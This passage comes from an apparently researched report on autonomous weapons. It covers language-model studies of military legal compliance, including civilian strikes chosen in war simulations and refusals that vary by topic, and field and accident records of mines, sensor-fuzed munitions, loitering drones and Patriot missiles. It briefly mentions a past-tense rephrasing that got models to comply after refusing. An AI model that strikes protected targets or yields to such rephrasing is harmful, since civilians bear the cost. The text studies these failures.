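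OpenAI's o3-mini gave a reason for only 8 percent of its refusals, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 25 percent. When the researchers added a general instruction that listed prohibited acts and asked the models to mention the law, those figures rose to 32 and 98 percent. An explained refusal would be much more useful to an operator, which is also why Arkin's governor reports which constraint blocked an attack.

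These results support the idea that a machine could refuse a plainly criminal order, but the requests made the crime easy to recognize. A real order is more likely to describe a building as a command post. Mavi and colleagues also found weaknesses when requests used technical language or asked for computer code. They cite other research in which models that refused a harmful request complied after the researchers put it in the past tense, a change that would be unlikely to sway a soldier who had refused to shell a village.

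Mavi and colleagues tested only models trained to refuse harmful requests, and a military model might not have that training. A refusal rate also doesn't measure how a model responds to lawful orders, so a weapon that never fired would score 100 percent. A test for military use would have to include lawful attacks and count how often the model mistakenly refused them.

### Choosing targets in a simulated war

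In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had language models run countries in a simulated air conflict. Each run lasted 14 turns and had six unnamed countries, all controlled by the same model. On every turn, each country chose three actions from a list of 30 that included both diplomacy and strikes. Five of the possible targets were military, five dual-use, such as a bridge or power plant, and five civilian, such as a hospital or refugee camp.

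Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each of three models, setting the crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Meta's Llama 3.1 struck at least one civilian target in two thirds of its runs and averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in about a third of its runs and averaged 1.50, and Google's Gemini 2.5 did so in a sixth and averaged 0.90. The region made no clear difference.

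Each run involves 252 choices, because six countries make three choices on each of 14 turns. Even Llama therefore chose a civilian target only about 1.4 percent of the time, but it did so at least once in most of its runs. A weapon's record can likewise look good or alarming depending on whether someone counts single decisions or whole campaigns.

The models became less restrained as the fighting went on. Drinkall assigned each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of deaths based on past attacks, and the average for the targets the models chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall intends these values only for comparing models, but the rise suggests that a system may pass a legal test at the start of a long mission and behave worse later. A test made up of separate, single questions would miss this change.

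The list of actions described the hospital as a civilian hospital, so poor recognition can't explain these strikes. But playing a government in an escalating war is very different from controlling a single munition, and the rules of the game may have encouraged retaliation. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, so the results are historical and don't show how current systems behave. Drinkall also doesn't treat the civilian strikes as departures from one correct strategy, because decisions in war rarely have a single right answer.

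### Newer models and harder legal questions

Li, Wang and colleagues (*WARBENCH*, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 written scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. They removed the names of countries and places and discarded scenarios that the models seemed to have memorized. The scenarios include dilemmas such as human shields, cultural sites and military targets beside protected buildings. Three experts in military law wrote checklists for scoring the answers, and three language models applied the checklists and voted.

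| Model | Refused to answer | Mentioned the applicable constraints | Complied with legal constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18% | 84% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 83% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 78% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3% | 75% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5% | 70% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 30% | 39% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 2% | 29% | 35% |
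| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 25% | 31% |

The best model broke about one legal constraint in twelve, and the leading companies have since released stronger models. Models that mentioned more of the constraints also obeyed more of them. Li and colleagues infer that most violations came from failing to notice a constraint rather than ignoring one the model had noticed. If they are right, compliance may improve quickly, because language models have become much better at noticing what a text implies.

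Models that refused more often did not obey the law better. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied less with the law when it answered. The three closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none of the nine models tested refused scenarios from the former Soviet region, where the violence was just as bad. Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to company policy on sensitive topics rather than to an understanding of the law.

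Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of the violations, the largest share, but it is also the category with the least reliable scoring. The three experts based their checklists on past cases. Three other experts might have set a different limit on acceptable force, so some of the answers scored as violations may be ones that many officers would accept. The scoring is probably much more reliable for attacks on protected sites, which made up 27 percent of the violations, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians, which made up 19 percent.

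GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the answers and were also among the models being tested, which raises another doubt. The checklists limit how much a grader can favor answers like its own, but independent graders would have been better.

The three small models matter most for a weapon that has to work alone, because they can run on portable hardware. When Li and colleagues ran them on a gaming laptop, the models authorized strikes on hospitals and showed no sign of accounting for hospitals' protected status. Compression, which makes a model smaller and faster, cut Llama 3.2's compliance from 31 to 7.5 percent, and the compressed version still took 17 seconds per decision. Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.2 are old, so current small models may do considerably better.

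An army could instead connect its weapons to a large model in a data center, but an enemy might jam the connection. A connection good enough for the model would also often let a person look at the target. The results therefore support using large models as advisers more than using them to make judgments inside an isolated munition.

Li and colleagues also scored the tactical quality of the plans from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.94 in open country to 0.80 in cities, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 0.85 to 0.64. The models did worst in cities, where people most want a weapon that can judge because a simple target profile produces so many false matches. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers deleted 20 to 80 percent of the sentences or inserted contradictory reports. Models that reasoned explicitly before answering committed fewer violations.

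### The same facts with different countries

The law should apply in the same way whichever country is attacking. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models apply it evenly, using 5,600 pairs of questions about possible war crimes and other violations of international law. The questions in each pair differed only in which country was the attacker and which was the victim. Seven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had to classify the act, rate its severity and argue for each side. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored how differently they treated the two countries, from 0 for no difference to 15.

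This design needs no answer key, because if the two answers in a pair differ in substance, at least one of them must be wrong.

The models averaged between 2.87 and 4.96 points on countries in conflict or political tension. Some of this was ordinary inconsistency, since answers also changed when Abboud and colleagues reworded only the opening sentence. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points for these rivals, compared with 0.57 for invented countries and real ones without a recent conflict. All seven models treated rivals less evenly than they treated the other countries.

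The differences were largest for China and Taiwan, followed by Russia and Ukraine. Two of the Chinese models, both from Alibaba's Qwen family, dismissed some scenarios as false when one country was the attacker but accepted them when the other was. The larger model did this in 14 percent of the pairs involving rivals and the smaller in 22 percent. A military user could easily miss this bias, because each answer may look reasonable on its own.

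Abboud and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off or set it to low, so the models might be more consistent with more reasoning. When a question has already stated the facts, the plausibility of an invasion should not affect its legal classification, even though a model might reasonably find one invasion more plausible than another based on the real country names.

A pressure fuze has no such bias, because it responds to 10 kg of weight in the same way whether it comes from a Russian, a Ukrainian or a child. Consistency is an advantage of fixed rules, but it also means they repeat the same mistakes. The gap between American and Israeli officers suggests that politics affects people's judgments too. None of the four studies tested officers or lawyers on its questions, so they cannot show whether the models are less consistent than the people they might advise.

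### From written scenarios to sensors

All four studies gave the models written descriptions of the facts. When a description mentions a clinic, the model doesn't have to identify it, but a weapon would have to find the clinic in a blurred aerial image, which is the hardest part of the task. A model might know every rule that protects the wounded and still mistake a wounded man lying in a ditch for a sniper. High scores on these tests are evidence of legal knowledge, which is necessary for judging an attack but far from enough.

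The test with deleted sentences is a little closer to battlefield conditions. But missing information is easier to handle than false information, as when smoke makes a tractor look like a tank, because a careful system can notice when it lacks information.

Automatic target recognition is software that labels objects in sensor data. A common way to test it is to set aside some of the collected images before training and count how many the software later labels correctly. If those images come from the same cameras, places and seasons as the training images, the test is easy. A harder test uses conditions missing from the training images, such as camouflage nets, a different sensor, or snow when the software was trained on summer scenes.

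Researchers should also report the results separately for each condition, because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1 percent of 900 summer images and 30 percent of 100 winter images. Its overall error rate is 3.9 percent. A commander who saw only that figure would not know that the classifier could get about 30 in every 100 images wrong in winter.

Testers also need many objects that belong to none of the software's categories. A classifier trained to separate tanks from trucks may do so almost perfectly, but testers can't know how it will classify a combine harvester until they show it one. How often a weapon mistakes such objects for targets can matter more than how well it tells one kind of tank from another.

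Enemies will try to deceive the software, so a serious test would have a separate team try to fool it and try again after every fix. The team should try both to make tanks look harmless and to make harmless objects look like tanks. A fixed profile needs the same test, but the team can work from the written rule and list the signals that would satisfy it.

Simple sensors can also fail when conditions change. A seeker that detects hot engines may miss a tank that has been parked all night and home in on a burning car. But an engineer can usually predict these mistakes from the targeting rule before any testing.

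People also use weapons and advice when they are tired and short of time. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, argue that testers should examine the model, data, screen, operator and chain of command together. In *Testing the Limits* (2026), they write that AI companies' standard safety tests leave out international law and military decision support. A model that does well on a fixed set of questions may do much worse when people have seconds to check each of thousands of answers.

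Shoker and Dorsey cite a US Defense Department claim that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent during an Army exercise. Nobody outside the department has verified the figure, which measures only speed. The staff could have used the time saved to check more carefully or to approve more targets, and only a test that counted their mistakes would show which.

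### A trial of both kinds of weapon

The language-model studies compare models with one another, but choosing between weapons requires testing a fixed profile and a capable system on the same scenes. A useful trial would take place on a training range, where the organizers know which truck carries ammunition because they loaded it, so they could score both systems on distinction, at least. The scenes could include civilian vehicles that resemble military ones, a bus that soldiers get out of halfway through, people who surrender, a marked clinic and decoys.

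Each system would need the sensors it would have in use, and trained soldiers should judge the same scenes with the same information and time. Some scenes should resemble the capable system's training conditions, and others should be new to it. On proportionality, the organizers could ask a panel of officers and lawyers for their judgments and report the full range, rather than treating the average as correct.

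The tests need many scenes. If one system makes wrongful strikes in 2 percent of scenes and the other in 1 percent, testers need about 2,300 independent scenes for each system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Testing both systems on the same scenes can reduce that number. Simulation makes thousands of scenes practical, but the result then depends on how closely the simulated smoke and mud resemble real smoke and mud.

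The scoring must also count missed targets. A radar seeker would ignore nearly everything in a town and make very few wrongful strikes, but it would also fail to strike the ammunition truck. Comparing the systems at the same number of lawful strikes would prevent a weapon from scoring better simply because it strikes less often.

A second stage could let commanders choose where and how long to use each weapon. They would probably keep the radar seeker away from the town and send the more capable system into it. Testers could then measure the harm each weapon would cause in practice, including harm from any extra attacks that commanders order because they trust the more capable one.

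## Field records of mines, sensor-fuzed munitions and radar-seeking drones

Armies have used weapons with simple target profiles for generations, so field records already provide some of the evidence a trial would produce, although nobody collected it for that purpose. Pressure mines, sensor-fuzed munitions (which fire at hot, vehicle-shaped objects) and the radar-seeking Harpy drone have very different records.

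### Counting mine casualties

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines publishes an annual casualty count, Landmine Monitor. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about 84 percent of them civilians, according to the latest edition as reported in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The total was 10 percent higher than in 2024 and the highest since 2020, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a mine-clearing charity. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives at least 1,955 deaths and 4,930 injuries, which leaves 44 people whose fate is apparently unrecorded.

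In summaries of the new edition, ABC News says children made up half of civilian casualties in 2025, while MAG says they made up half of all casualties. The previous edition, ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), calculated the children's share only among civilian casualties of known age, and it was 46 percent for 2024. The new figure probably refers to the same group.

These totals also include things that are not autonomous weapons. Someone fired an unexploded artillery shell at a particular place, and it has no target profile. The 2025 edition separates the devices for 2024:

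| Device | Casualties in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised mines | 2,077 | 33% |
| Factory-made anti-personnel mines | 1,540 | 25% |
| Mines of unspecified type | 761 | 12% |
| Anti-vehicle mines | 157 | 3% |
| Unexploded cluster submunitions | 58 | 1% |
| Other explosive remnants, such as shells and grenades | 1,431 | 23% |
| Unidentified mines or remnants | 255 | 4% |

Mines of all kinds caused 4,535 casualties in the 2024 count, or 72 percent of the total, but they killed or injured only 671 of the 1,701 children. Explosive remnants other than cluster submunitions killed or injured 945. Children pick up shells and grenades, sometimes mistaking them for toys. The overall share of children among casualties therefore mostly reflects harm from these remnants rather than from mines.

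Recorded casualties from factory-made mines rose from 439 in 2020 to 1,540 in 2024, while those from improvised mines were about the same in both years. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the 2025 toll partly to new use, production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty that bans these mines, citing regional security.

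Some of the table's 2,077 casualties from improvised mines may belong under anti-vehicle mines. The ICBL counts any homemade device that its victim sets off as an improvised mine. Most seem to go off under a person's weight, but after an explosion investigators usually can't establish how sensitive the fuze was.

### Who is missing from the count

Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the ICBL's research arm, compiles its casualty totals from government reports, answers to questionnaires, news stories and a database of conflict events. Its researchers don't report from war zones, and some countries at war have no working system for recording casualties, so the totals are minimums. The totals can also change a great deal as reports come in. In June 2026, the Monitor (2026) listed 745 casualties in Myanmar for 2025, and by November the figure was 1,891.

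In 2024, civilians made up 90 percent of the recorded casualties whose status was known. This doesn't show how often mines hit the wrong person, because the count almost certainly leaves out most military casualties, which armies at war seldom publish. For Ukraine, the ICBL recorded 293 casualties in 2024, only ten more than the 283 civilian casualties the UN human rights office recorded. Two large armies fought across heavily mined ground there all year and must have lost far more than ten people to mines.

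The civilian share of all mine explosions is therefore unknown and probably well below 90 percent. This doesn't lower the recorded number of civilians hurt, which is an undercount. But it means that researchers can't calculate a false-match rate from mine casualty records, even though these are the best for any weapon with a simple target profile.

### Why such a simple rule does so much harm

A fuze triggered by a 10 kg weight can be set off by a soldier or a two-year-old, and the ICBL calls mines inherently indiscriminate because nobody can direct one at a specific person. Mines cause casualties partly because this trigger is so broad, and partly because they stay active after the conditions their users had in mind have gone.

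When soldiers lay a minefield in front of an advancing army, many of the people who approach it may be lawful targets. Once the army leaves, no lawful targets remain, so every later match is false. Civilians return home at about the same time. In Syria, recorded casualties from mines and remnants rose from 1,015 in 2024 to 1,602 in 2025, after the Assad government fell and many displaced people returned. Most of the devices were already in the ground. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, who co-wrote the new Landmine Monitor, told the Associated Press that "Syria is huge, but it is a post-war crisis."

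That period can last for decades. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that 32 countries still have clearance deadlines under the mine ban treaty, and 26 of them have been working toward theirs for at least 20 years. Commanders know exactly what the fuze will do, but few could foresee who will walk through a field 20 years later.

Fences and warning signs reduce the harm but don't keep everyone out. The ICBL notes that residents often enter areas they know to be dangerous because they have no other land to farm or no safer path to school. Croatia has tried a phone app that uses GPS to warn people when they come close to a hazardous area, though it can't warn a child who has no phone. The app gives potential victims some of the information that a fuze lacks, but it also shifts responsibility onto them, which Brehm objected to when she wrote about clearing areas for autonomous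 weapons.

Most mines never hurt anyone. In 2024, countries in the Mine Ban Treaty destroyed at least 105,640 anti-personnel mines that had been laid in the ground, nearly 70 times the number of people whom factory-made anti-personnel mines are known to have killed or injured worldwide that year. The two figures cover different countries (Myanmar, which has the most casualties, is outside the treaty), so their ratio is not a reliable casualty rate per mine. Still, the average mine may do little harm while mines as a whole do enormous harm because there are so many of them.

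### Munitions that search for a vehicle

Sensor-fuzed munitions address two of the main complaints about mines. Their target profile is narrower, so a person on foot should not match it, and they should be active for only seconds.

The American CBU-105 is a bomb that opens in the air and releases ten canisters on parachutes. Near the ground, a small rocket lifts and spins each canister, which throws out four discs called Skeets. As a Skeet spins, an infrared sensor sweeps the ground for heat and a laser measures changes in height. If the readings suggest a vehicle, the Skeet fires a metal slug down at the vehicle's roof. A Skeet that finds nothing should destroy itself within seconds, and one that reaches the ground intact should soon lose the power to explode.

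Older cluster munitions scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs over an area, and many of those bombs fail to explode and then act like mines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans them. Its definition excludes a munition that meets all five of these conditions:

1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
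4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism, which blows it up if it has not found a target.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which makes it inoperable once a component such as its battery runs out.

Germany's SMArt 155, an artillery shell that carries two large submunitions, is an example of a weapon designed within these limits.

Most of the conditions limit the weapon's operating envelope more than its target profile. The cap on numbers limits how many strikes one munition can make, the weight requirement makes it hard to pack in many submunitions, and the last two conditions limit how long a failed submunition stays dangerous. Only the third condition concerns what the weapon detects, and it requires the weapon to detect a single object, which need not be military. A munition that the treaty allows could therefore identify a warm bus as a target. The exemption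 also depends on the munition's design and sets no minimum success rate in combat.

The CBU-105 fails the first two conditions because it carries 40 Skeets, each weighing less than 4 kg. But the United States and Saudi Arabia have not joined the treaty, and the Saudi air force bought the weapon. American export rules required that no more than 1 percent of the submunitions remain unexploded and barred the buyer from using them where civilians were known to be present.

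### The CBU-105 in Yemen

A Saudi-led coalition began bombing Houthi forces in Yemen in March 2015. That spring, Human Rights Watch identified CBU-105s in the northern governorate of Saada from photographs, video and remnants. Satellite images placed one attack within 600 meters of several dozen village buildings. By February 2016 the organization had investigated at least five CBU-105 attacks in four governorates. One in December 2015 wounded a woman and two children in their homes in a port town on the Red Sea.

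Investigators also found canisters with Skeets still attached. Those weapons had failed before their sensors could search for targets, and their self-destruction mechanisms had not destroyed the explosives. A canister that fails to release all four Skeets leaves 10 percent of the bomb's load unexploded, ten times the American limit.

The investigators' findings establish that the safety features could fail in use and that the buyer used the weapon near homes. To estimate the failure rate, investigators would also need to know how many bombs the coalition dropped, because people photograph the canisters that failed, while a bomb that worked leaves little to find. The findings therefore don't prove that the weapon fails 10 percent of the time. Even if each Skeet had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, about a third of all CBU-105s would leave at least one dud.

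The people injured indoors in the port town were probably not what the sensors had matched, because a house is neither hot nor shaped like a vehicle. A strike on a nearby vehicle, a malfunction or a Skeet destroying itself overhead could have wounded them. A test that measured only whether Skeets recognized vehicles might have missed all three causes.

American bombers first used the CBU-105 in 2003, against a column of Iraqi vehicles. Nearly every hot vehicle in such a column is military. In a Yemeni village, the same sensors have pickups, tractors and families within range. In 2016 the United States suspended deliveries of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia, and Textron announced it would stop making the CBU-105.

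### The Harpy and the Harop

A radar signal is a much narrower trigger than weight or heat. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), by Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark and Tom Watts of Royal Holloway, University of London, describes two Israeli weapons that react differently to radar signals. According to the paper, Israel Aerospace Industries developed one of them, the Harpy, in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air defenses. China, India, South Korea and Turkey bought versions of it.

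Before launch, the user chooses an area and the radar frequencies to look for. The Harpy flies there by a programmed route or GPS coordinates and circles until its receiver detects a matching signal. It can then attack the radar without an operator's direct supervision. If the radar shuts down and the Harpy breaks off its attack, it can resume circling. The manufacturer now advertises an endurance of nine hours, more than the two and a half that Scharre used in his comparison.

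The Harpy's break-off feature protects whatever is around a silent radar only temporarily. The radar's crew can escape by switching it off, though this also helps the attacker by leaving the air defense blind. If the crew then drives a mobile radar into a town and switches it back on, the Harpy may resume the attack in surroundings that its user never assessed.

The Harop, which the same company unveiled in 2009, carries a camera and a two-way data link. It flies by itself to a holding area, where an operator takes over and chooses the target. Bode and Watts identify four points at which the operator can exercise control: choosing the area, redirecting the flight, inspecting the target on video before authorizing the attack, and aborting the attack if something has changed. After an abort, the operator can attack again with the same munition.

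In this case, the newer weapon involves a person more closely in the strike, possibly because it attacks a wider range of targets. A listed radar signal is good evidence of a military object, but someone has to look at a vehicle on a road to tell whether it is military. The Israeli engineers widened the range of targets by adding a camera and an operator, without relying on software to judge what was lawful.

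The operator's involvement depends on the data link. The Harpy also gained an optional one in the early 2000s, so even an army that owns Harpies may use them with a person in control. Outsiders can't see how armies use either weapon, and Bode and Watts could not verify whether or when either had operated autonomously.

### What a radar signal leaves out

A radar signal carries no information about who or what is near the antenna, as the example of the radar beside a hospital showed. A Harop's operator might see on video that a school bus is parked there, given a clear view and enough time. A Harpy's user has to rule out, before launch, the presence of civilians near any radar in the search area.

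Some of the civilian radars used by airports, weather services and ships transmit in frequency bands that military radars also use, so a target profile that specified only a frequency band could match them. Specifying the length and spacing of the pulses as well would make this much less likely, but a radar crew can sometimes change these settings, and the profile would then fail to match the enemy's radar. Armies keep their signature libraries secret, so outsiders cannot calculate how often a civilian radar would match.

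Even with a perfect library of radar signals, a drone could identify a radar's model but not who depends on it. If the air force and air traffic controllers share a radar, its military use may make it a military objective, but destroying it could leave the controllers unable to see airliners.

An enemy may also move its radars, launchers and tanks into towns because machines can find them so easily in the open. Bode and Watts quote the scholar Jack McDonald's argument that an army facing autonomous weapons does best to surround itself with "clutter" that impedes them. Operating areas without civilians would then be hardest to find when fighting the enemies most worth attacking.

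### From radars to people

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired by 2023. Fourteen had target profiles for attacking people, and manufacturers advertised 18 for use in urban areas. Most were sold as weapons that need an operator's approval for each strike, so they are not clearly autonomous, but some seemed to have a dormant ability to find, select and attack targets without that approval. Only two, the Turkish Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3, appeared to use AI in targeting.

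The catalogue therefore shows two changes since the Harpy. Manufacturers now advertise that a person takes part in the decision to strike, and the targets have changed from radars to vehicles and people, whose status is much harder to determine from sensor data. Bode and Watts argue that the operator's control may be more nominal than real. The operator has to accept or reject what the software proposes, and earlier research on automation found that people tend to trust such suggestions too readily. An infantryman who launches a munition from a backpack under fire is also likely to check them less carefully than an operator in the calm conditions shown in the brochures.

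This argument about how control weakens is plausible, but the catalogue cannot measure that weakening. It records what companies and armies have published, and companies have reasons both to reassure buyers that a person stays in control and to hint that the weapon will work when the enemy jams the link. Measuring the weakening would require data such as approval times for actual strikes or the share of suggested targets that operators rejected.

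Bode and Watts also compare loitering munitions with inaccurate explosive weapons, because at launch nobody knows where the warhead will land. The anti-personnel and anti-armor munitions in the catalogue have ranges of 5 to 50 km. A circle with a 50 km radius covers about 7,850 square kilometers, more than three times the area of Luxembourg. The comparison works well for a munition that attacks by itself, but less well if an operator watches the video and approves the strike. The operator then knows where the warhead will land before it explodes and can withhold approval, whereas nobody can stop an inaccurate shell after firing it.

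### Comparing the three records

All three weapons have readable rules, but the rules match very different shares of the world and stay in force for very different times.

| | Pressure mine | CBU-105 | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What meets the profile | Almost any person, or a vehicle | Most warm vehicles | Radars with listed signals |
| Intended time in action | Until someone clears it or it stops working | Seconds after release | Up to nine hours |
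| Chance to intervene | None without approaching the mine | None after release | Only with a data link |
| Public record of harm | 4,535 casualties from all mines in 2024 | At least five investigated attacks in Yemen, with injuries and duds | No count of strikes or casualties |

Much of the contrast in the last row comes from the number of weapons made. Countries in the mine ban treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled anti-personnel mines, far more than the number of Harpies ever built. The breadth of the profile also matters, because most civilians weigh more than 10 kg and very few have a military radar. The table alone can't show how much of the difference comes from duration, place or surroundings.

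Comparing one kind of weapon across settings is more informative because the rule stays the same. In Syria, casualties rose when civilians returned to already contaminated ground. One air force used the CBU-105 against a military column, and another later used it at the edge of villages. Neither case is a controlled experiment, since returning Syrians also encountered shells and grenades, and the two air forces may have aimed differently. But both fit the false-match formula's prediction that a fixed rule does more harm when more civilians are exposed to it. Exposure also grows the longer a weapon stays active. A mine that stays live for 20 years is exposed to passersby for about 175,000 hours, more than 19,000 times the length of a Harpy's flight.

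*Increasing complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organization PAX, gives three reasons why older defensive systems are easier to control. Their users know roughly where force will occur, stay on the spot, and can understand what might trigger the weapon. Buried mines and the radar-seeking Harpy drone also have simple target profiles that their users can understand, but they lack some of the other safeguards. Soldiers who bury a mine know roughly where it will explode, but they have usually left by then. A Harpy searches a wide area far from its user.

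The Harpy's main advantage over a mine is that it eventually runs out of fuel, but engineers could remove that advantage. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* notes that some loitering munitions can already land inert and fly again after refueling. A future version that could land, wait and take off by itself when a signal appeared would remain a threat for as long as a mine and strike at the range of an aircraft, with no change to its target profile.

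### No total to divide by

Calculating a wrongful-strike rate requires the number of wrongful strikes and the total number of strikes. Public records of wrongful strikes are incomplete for mines, limited to a few investigated cases for the CBU-105 and almost nonexistent for the Harpy. The total number of strikes isn't public for any of the three. Three wrongful strikes would be alarming in 30 launches but a very good result in 3,000, and nobody outside the armed forces knows which total is closer to the truth. The lack of known civilian deaths from Harpies is therefore weak evidence that they are safe, especially since it isn't clear that anyone has used them autonomously.

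The people who publish information also choose what to look for. Manufacturers show successful hits, and campaigners investigate civilian casualties because they want to prevent them. Residents can lead a researcher to a mine crater or an unexploded Skeet, but a strike on a radar inside a closed military base may leave evidence that only the side that was attacked can examine.

During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India said it had struck Pakistani air-defense radars. Pakistan's military said it had shot down 25 Harop drones and that a civilian had died. Neither account gave the number of munitions India had launched, what each one had hit, or how often an operator had called off an attack.

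## Accident reports from air-defense guns and missiles

Air-defense weapons have accidentally hit their own side several times. Investigators of these accidents can question the crew, recover the wreckage and check what the software displayed, whereas outsiders can seldom examine a strike on an enemy's radar. Most of these weapons follow a fixed rule about how an object moves or reflects radar, and a person usually sits at the controls. The inquiries therefore provide evidence of how such rules fail and how much the person helps.

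### A jet that met the criteria for a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army battery of Patriot surface-to-air missiles shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Patriot system's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, and the crew fired to protect themselves.

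The computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a friendly identification signal, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). An analysis in The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the characteristics the computer checked. The criteria were very broad because they had to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat in Iraq.

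A signal identifying the Tornado as friendly would have prevented the mistake. Ground equipment sends a coded query and a friendly aircraft replies automatically, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure might have stopped both replies.

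The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the jet's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air traffic. The board used "autonomous" to mean that the battery was operating cut off from headquarters; the crew still made the decision to fire.

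US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and it blamed the misidentification on the jet's failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also blamed the criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the route that planners had given the aircraft. Its explanation is more useful for judging target profiles because transponders sometimes fail, and with criteria that broad, any friendly jet with a dead transponder was in danger on that descent.

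A person approved this strike, but the approval added little protection because the crew's main evidence was an on-screen symbol produced by the same broad criteria.

### An order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready.

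*Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and similar systems, describes how this safeguard failed on 2 April. Radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

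Central Command published a different version, which The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarized. In that version, one battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, as did the command center and then a second battery closer to the front. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the command center ordered the launch of two missiles.

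These accounts disagree about what the radar had detected and whether anyone meant to fire. Tighter criteria might have helped if the track came from the jet, but they might not have if it came from interference, because a false track can look exactly like a missile. If Central Command's account is right, the crews also gave too much weight to agreement between two batteries of the same type. A different kind of sensor would have been a much better check.

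Hawley traces both accidents to the origins of the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among many aircraft, so it has many more chances to misclassify one. The Army told crews not to use the automatic mode when it first fielded Patriot.

Crews used the Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army celebrated the results. It then gave operators less training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. But the success was doubtful. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) contrasts the official claim that Patriots destroyed 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia with a congressional report that put the overall figure below 9 percent.

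Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he has a stake in this explanation. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reached a similar conclusion. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. Such a design would suit a heavy missile attack, but in the month of fighting in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

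The board also found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that the different air-defense systems did not share what they detected. The board still considered Patriot's missile defense a substantial success, with eight certain interceptions and one probable.

Its remedies included repairing the identification system, giving operators more control and setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft. None of these requires a machine capable of judgment. A corridor changes the operating envelope. The British board's tighter criteria would narrow the target profile, but the weapon might then miss a real missile that flies slightly slower than expected.

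The Air Force responded by withdrawing the Patriot batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defense. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

### Watching a weapon that acts in seconds

Bode and Watts doubt that the human supervision the ICRC asks for works with fast air defenses. They catalogued 28 systems from public sources and examined in detail four that had brought down aircraft by mistake.

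In their account, operators gradually lose control. Each upgrade automates another task, until the operator's main job is to watch. Hawley quotes an American general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Boredom makes operators' attention drift. They also lose practice at the automated tasks and may no longer understand how the software classifies an object. When something unusual happens, they must notice it, work out what is wrong and overrule the machine in very little time. In automatic mode, many close-range systems can fire about six seconds after detecting a target.

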